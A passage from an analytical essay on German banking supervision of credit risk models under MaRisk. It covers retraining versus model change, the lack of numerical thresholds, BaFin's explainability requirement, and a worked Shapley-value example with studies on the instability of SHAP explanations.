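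In most of the published replies, respondents saw little need for such frequent retraining of risk models. One respondent retrained only when it expected an improvement, and dropped the new version if it was no better. Another wanted monitoring to identify and explain any large jumps in the results. Fraud detection was an exception, presumably because fraudsters change their methods quickly.

There was less agreement about when retraining goes beyond maintenance and becomes a model change. This matters especially in Pillar 1, where a model change may need the supervisor's approval. BaFin and the Bundesbank gave the example that updating the probability distributions in a traditional counterparty risk model generally counts as maintenance. Retraining a neural network can go further and change its structure, such as the number of layers. Many small adjustments can also add up to a very different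 model, even if none of them looks important on its own.

Several respondents wanted to treat all training as maintenance, including the tuning of hyperparameters, the settings that control how a model learns. One proposed that only a modified learning process should count as a change. Others asked the supervisors for clear criteria. The 2022 summary concluded that the definition needed refining, but neither it nor the module provides a new one.

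The proposal to look only at the learning process is convenient for banks but unconvincing for lending, because the process could stay the same while the new model rejected many people the old one had accepted. It would be better to look at the results as well, such as how many applicants move to another score band or receive a different decision.

In Pillar 2, the distinction mainly affects when the bank has to check the retrained version. If it is a new model, paragraph 2 requires an assessment before the bank uses it. If retraining is maintenance, paragraph 5 still requires the bank to analyse the effect, but does not clearly require it to do so before use. If the model decides on loans automatically, it only makes sense to check before use.

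### No numerical thresholds

The module does not set a minimum accuracy, a maximum drift or a number of overrides above which a bank must act. It also does not specify whether the bank with 260 defaults should recalibrate its score, retrain it or wait another year.

The expert committee's minutes from August 2023, June 2024 and November 2024 do not fill this gap. The June 2024 minutes contain two answers on the module, both about its scope. The banks had asked for help deciding what counts as a model. The supervisors replied that not every use of mathematical or statistical methods counts as one, but that they lacked the empirical surveys to exclude whole types of method. They said banks should develop their own criteria.

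The other answer concerned models that a bank uses for both regulatory capital and its own risk management. The banks wanted the CRR exclusion to cover all approved models. The supervisors said this depended on the use, because a different use under Pillar 2 could make the model more complex or riskier, and the bank might then have to check this separately. The exclusion is therefore narrower in practice than its wording suggests. A bank that uses an approved model in lending should at least document whether it uses the model the same way there as for regulatory capital.

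None of the banks' questions in November 2024 concerned the module, according to the Bundesbank's *Protokoll zur virtuellen Sitzung des Fachgremiums MaRisk am 27. November 2024* (2024). Paragraphs 2 to 5 may have caused few problems, or banks may have avoided asking because the answer might be stricter than their own practice.

According to an earlier answer in the Bundesbank's *Protokoll zur virtuellen Sitzung des Fachgremiums MaRisk am 23.08.2023* (2023), banks must assess whether the risks from using their models are material. If they are, and the bank has not already allowed for them in its risk-bearing capacity methods, it must quantify them and either set aside capital or reduce them in some other way. The bank does not have to treat model risk as a separate category. Here, too, the supervisors gave no figure for what counts as "material".

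There are good reasons not to set general thresholds. In the invented example, 60 extra defaults are either overwhelming evidence against the score or fairly normal, depending on whether defaults are slightly correlated. The stability index stays below the usual warning level even though defaults are 30% higher than predicted. A fixed limit would suit some models badly, and banks might do just enough to stay within it.

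The disadvantage is that a bank may learn only during an inspection that the examiner disagrees with its judgement. The 2026 amendment does not remove this uncertainty. In their briefing, the Bundesbank and BaFin promised fewer checklists and more discretion for both banks and supervisors, and acknowledged that this could create new challenges for inspections. They also insisted that risk measurement must still work.

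The freedom seems worth the uncertainty, provided that banks set their own limits. The bank in the example could have decided in advance to investigate whenever defaults exceeded the prediction by 20%, and chosen who would then decide what to do. An examiner might still find 20% too lenient, but could see the reasons for it and check whether the bank had acted. A limit chosen after the bank has seen the 260 defaults is much less useful, because the bank can always choose one that the model passes.

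## Explaining what the model does

Paragraph 6, in the wording of 29 May 2024, requires "sufficient explainability" (*hinreichende Erklärbarkeit*) as well as accuracy, particularly for models with characteristics of technology-enabled innovation and artificial intelligence. BaFin requires both because a bank may be unable to tell an applicant why it rejected them even when its score passes every accuracy test.

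In its note on the paragraph, BaFin counts a model as explainable if it is possible to show how the inputs affect the outputs (the *Wirkungszusammenhänge*). This is easy with logistic regression, because the bank can list the weights. If the weight for a missed payment is 0.45, each missed payment adds 0.45 to the log-odds of default, whoever the applicant is. A neural network has no such list of fixed effects, because the effect of a missed payment may depend on the applicant's job, income and all the other inputs.

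BaFin says only that what counts as "sufficient" depends on the model's complexity, importance and risks. It does not specify whether the bank must show these relationships for the model as a whole or for each result. A bank that uses scores to decide on loans probably needs both, because validators want to know whether predicted risk generally rises with missed payments, and loan officers want to know why a particular applicant was rejected.

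### Correlations and causes

*Wirkung* means "effect", so an examiner could read the test as requiring the real causes of default. Few machine-learning models would then pass, because the algorithm uses whatever correlates with default. In the 2021 paper, BaFin and the Bundesbank wrote that risk models reflect "a causal link assumed by the modeller". Machine learning searches a much wider range of possible relationships and does not choose them mainly because they are causal.

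The German Banking Industry Committee was inconsistent about explainability in its 2021 reply to BaFin and the Bundesbank. It described machine learning as a method in which no direct relationship between the inputs and the result can be shown explicitly. Under BaFin's later test, that description would make every machine-learning model unexplainable. But the Committee also wrote that explainability should not be equated with causality, and that a bank can achieve explainability by understanding a model's main drivers and how sensitive the model is to them.

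This more relaxed view fits BaFin's wording better. The inputs and outputs belong to the model, and inside the model an input does have an effect, which anyone can test by changing it and checking the score. The bank must therefore show what the model does with missed payments, but it doesn't have to prove that missed payments cause defaults.

The drawback of this standard is that a bad model can meet it. For example, an overfitted model might rate people who apply on a Tuesday as riskier. If the bank can show that a Tuesday application adds 0.3 to the log-odds, the relationship is explainable in BaFin's sense, even though it is spurious. The bank has to reject it under paragraphs 2 and 5, which require the bank to justify the model's assumptions and examine its limits. Explainability is useful here mainly because it reveals the Tuesday effect, so that people can object to it.

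### No criteria for recognising AI

Paragraph 6 applies particularly to models with characteristics of AI, so the banks wanted to know how to recognise them. In its 2022 letter, coordinated by the Bundesverband deutscher Banken, the Committee asked for criteria that were as simple as possible. It also proposed a softer wording in case BaFin only wanted to make readers aware of such models.

The later text differs from that proposal by only one word, *auch* ("also"), but this probably isn't a success for the banks. The Committee had barely altered BaFin's sentence, and BaFin seems to have kept its original wording, since Schacht and Heuter report no change to this paragraph between the draft and the final text.

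BaFin did not provide the criteria either. The paragraph and its note are unchanged in the version that BaFin put into force on 30 June 2026.

This gap matters little for most models. A complex model needs more explaining anyway because of proportionality, so a bank gains nothing by arguing that the model isn't AI. The gap matters more for simple models, because BaFin's study of lending counted logistic regression as machine learning. An examiner who relied on that label could apply the stricter expectation to almost every scorecard in Germany. It would make more sense to use the characteristics in the 2021 paper, on which logistic regression scores low.

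### The argument about black boxes

The authorities did not rule out black boxes, models so complex that no one can describe how they turn inputs into outputs. In the 2021 paper they called this opacity "the price of better model performance" and accepted that better predictions could justify it. But an opaque model is harder to check, so errors are more likely to go undetected. The authorities expected modellers to show that the benefit justified the loss of comprehensibility, and said this also depended on how the bank used the model. They cared more about whether the model's behaviour was explainable and plausible than about whether people could follow every detail.

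Explanation methods, often called XAI for "explainable AI", estimate which inputs drove a complex model's output. BaFin and the Bundesbank found them highly promising and thought they could also help detect overfitting. However, they warned that these methods are themselves models, with their own assumptions and weaknesses, and that many were still being tested. BaFin repeats the warning on its website. A bank using these methods has to decide which one to apply and when, how many individual cases to examine, and whether the explanation is for a developer, a validator or a loan officer.

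The industry disagreed about how much these methods could achieve. In their 2022 summary, BaFin and the Bundesbank reported answers ranging from "XAI solves the black box problem" to "XAI does not fundamentally offer a way out of the black box dilemma". One respondent thought nobody should use a pure black box for risk models without at least a basic explanation. Another saw no problem as long as the output was stable and verifiable over time. Respondents also complained that the methods took so much work that they were worthwhile only for an extraordinarily good model. They thought it was too early for supervisory standards.

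The Committee took a position in between. It argued that explanation methods can show that a model is wrong but cannot sufficiently explain it, because the models are usually not causal. For example, if a method shows that a higher income raises an applicant's predicted risk, the bank has probably found a fault, but the model may still be wrong even if everything looks plausible.

The Committee was less clear about whether banks must sacrifice accuracy for explainability. It wrote that it saw no such trade-off, but gave advice under the same heading on how to handle one.

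Most respondents believed that only the final output needs to be explainable, not every intermediate step. The Committee compared a complex model to clockwork, in which one can see which cogs touch but not easily understand the whole mechanism. BaFin's test is compatible with the majority view because it refers only to inputs and outputs. In practice, however, an intermediate value must also be explainable if staff are allowed to replace it, since paragraph 4 counts this as an override and staff need to understand a value before changing it.

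### What rejected applicants can expect

The module does not mention customers, but BaFin wrote in its August 2023 article that the results of automated procedures, such as scores for fast loans, must be explainable. A bank that automatically rejects an application must be able to explain the decisive criteria to the customer, and must let them prove their creditworthiness with further documents.

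This is much more specific than paragraph 6. A bank could satisfy the test in BaFin's note with charts for its validators, but a customer needs the reasons for one decision. The article by two BaFin staff members is not a rule, so the bank might dispute that the module requires all this. Relying on that argument would be unwise, though, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation separately gives people the right to contest certain purely automated decisions.

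The word "decisive" is difficult to apply. If a criterion was decisive, the decision should have been different without it, but the most popular explanation methods do not directly show whether it would have been.

### An invented rejection

Suppose a bank rejects everyone whose probability of default is above 5%, and its machine-learning model gives an applicant 6.4%. To explain the result, the bank uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the facts about the applicant, and each gets a share of the log-odds:

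| | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| Base | −3.89 |
| Missed payments | +0.9 |
| Short employment | +0.5 |
| Income | −0.2 |
| Total | −2.69 |

The base corresponds to a probability of 2.0%. The total corresponds to e^(−2.69) / (1 + e^(−2.69)), or 6.4%, which is above the 5% limit (log-odds of −2.94). Without the 0.5 for short employment, the total would be −3.19, or 4.0%, which is below the limit. This doesn't necessarily mean that the bank would have accepted the applicant if they had been in their job for longer.

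To see why this can be wrong, one has to know how the method arrives at 0.5. It starts from a background, which in this example is a single reference person with no missed payments, ten years in the same job and an average income. The model gives this person the base value of −3.89. The method then replaces the reference person's facts with the applicant's, one at a time, and records how much each replacement changes the output. Because the change can depend on the order, it averages over all possible orders. For a fact *i* out of *d* facts, the formula is:

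φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other facts, and |S| is the number of facts in S. v(S) is the model's output when the facts in S come from the applicant and the rest come from the background.

Suppose this model treats missed payments and short employment as overlapping signs of the same trouble. Short employment adds 0.8 to the log-odds for someone with a clean record, but only 0.2 for someone who has also missed payments, which averages 0.5. Missed payments add 1.2 for someone with a long-standing job and 0.6 for someone with a new one, which averages 0.9. Income lowers the log-odds by 0.2 in every case.

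This applicant has missed payments, so the relevant figure for short employment is 0.2, not 0.5. The bank can find this out by changing the fact and running the model again:

| Applicant's data | Subtracting the contribution | Rerunning the model |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| No missed payments | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Ten years in the job | 4.0% | 5.3% |

Of the two factors, only the missed payments were decisive on their own. The applicant would still be above the limit with ten years in the job. If the bank named short employment as a decisive criterion, the applicant might document a longer career, and the bank would reject them again.

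The contributions in the example are correctly calculated and add up exactly to the score, but they don't fully describe how the model behaves. Many different models could produce the same three contributions for this applicant and respond differently when a fact changes. *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* (2026), a paper on predicting defaults, therefore goes too far in treating the exact sum as a guarantee of "a complete decomposition of the model's behaviour". *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) shows that the intuitive ways of reading such values work only if the model is stable or additive, depending on the reading. The model in the example is not additive, because the effect of one fact can depend on the others.

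When the bank reruns the model, it should use values that the applicant could really have, because ten years in a job is unrealistic for a 22-year-old and the training data will include few such people. The result shows only what the model's output would be, not that staying in the same job would make the applicant a safer borrower.

### How reliable the explanations are

The example had three facts and one reference person, so the contributions could be calculated exactly. With 30 facts, the formula requires calculations for more than 500 million sets per fact. SHAP, the usual software method for Shapley values, therefore often estimates them from samples, so the explanation can change from one run to the next.

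Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much SHAP explanations of the same prediction vary. They trained several types of model on four datasets, two of them about credit, and explained each prediction five times. For each run they drew a new background sample of 100 people but kept the model and the applicant the same.

The results depended heavily on the data. With one type of neural network and German Credit, a dataset of 988 borrowers, the most important fact for each applicant stayed in first place in about 96–97% of runs. With Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the figure was 70.2%. In the larger dataset, the most important fact differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs for the same applicant. A more sophisticated way of choosing the background reduced this to 32.0%.

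The contributions usually changed little. But if two facts contribute 0.52 and 0.50, a small change can reverse their order, and a customer who receives only the top reason then gets a different letter. In the invented rejection, with contributions of 0.9 and 0.5, a reversal would be much less likely.

In the larger credit dataset, Hwang and colleagues found that explanations of confident predictions sometimes varied more than those of uncertain ones. They counted a prediction as confident if the probability was at most 10% or at least 90%. The finding matters to lenders because most of their applicants have a probability of default well below 10%.

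A bank can also make explanations look more reliable than they are. When the researchers summarised the background data as a few typical cases, the runs agreed much more closely. But in the larger credit dataset, the top three facts then often differed from those they got using the full training data as background.

Retraining is another source of change. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 models on the same 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, using the same settings but different random seeds. The models were almost equally good at separating customers who defaulted from those who didn't. Lin and Wang then ranked the 79 variables by their total contribution in each model.

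The rankings were very similar overall, with an agreement of 0.9775 on a scale from 0 to 1. The credit limit ranked first in 96 of the 100 models, but one variable in the middle took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. The overall agreement is somewhat inflated because some variables apply to very few accounts and are bound to rank near the bottom. The variable that ranked last in every model applied to only two accounts. The study covers only one dataset and one type of model. It ranks variables for the whole portfolio, so it does not show how often the reasons for an individual rejection would change.

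The choice of explanation method also affects which variables appear most important. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) compared SHAP with LIME, which fits a simple model to a complex model's behaviour around a single case. On the German Credit data, the two methods agreed on only six of the ten most important variables. LIME was the most stable method in that comparison, but a stable method can still give misleading explanations.

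Banks can deal with some of this using a reasonable amount of computing time. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 predictions once, or roughly ten seconds each. Repeating that five times for every loan in a large portfolio would take a lot of computing time, which supports the 2021 respondents' view that banks can only use these methods on samples. Five runs for a single rejected applicant would take less than a minute. The bank could then keep only the reasons that appear in nearly every run, and rerun the model to check whether changing those factors would have changed the decision.

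An additive scorecard makes most of this work unnecessary. The bank can read each input's contribution directly from the weights, and subtracting that contribution gives the same result as rerunning the model without that input. A bank that prefers a black box should therefore weigh its better predictions against the extra work of explaining it.
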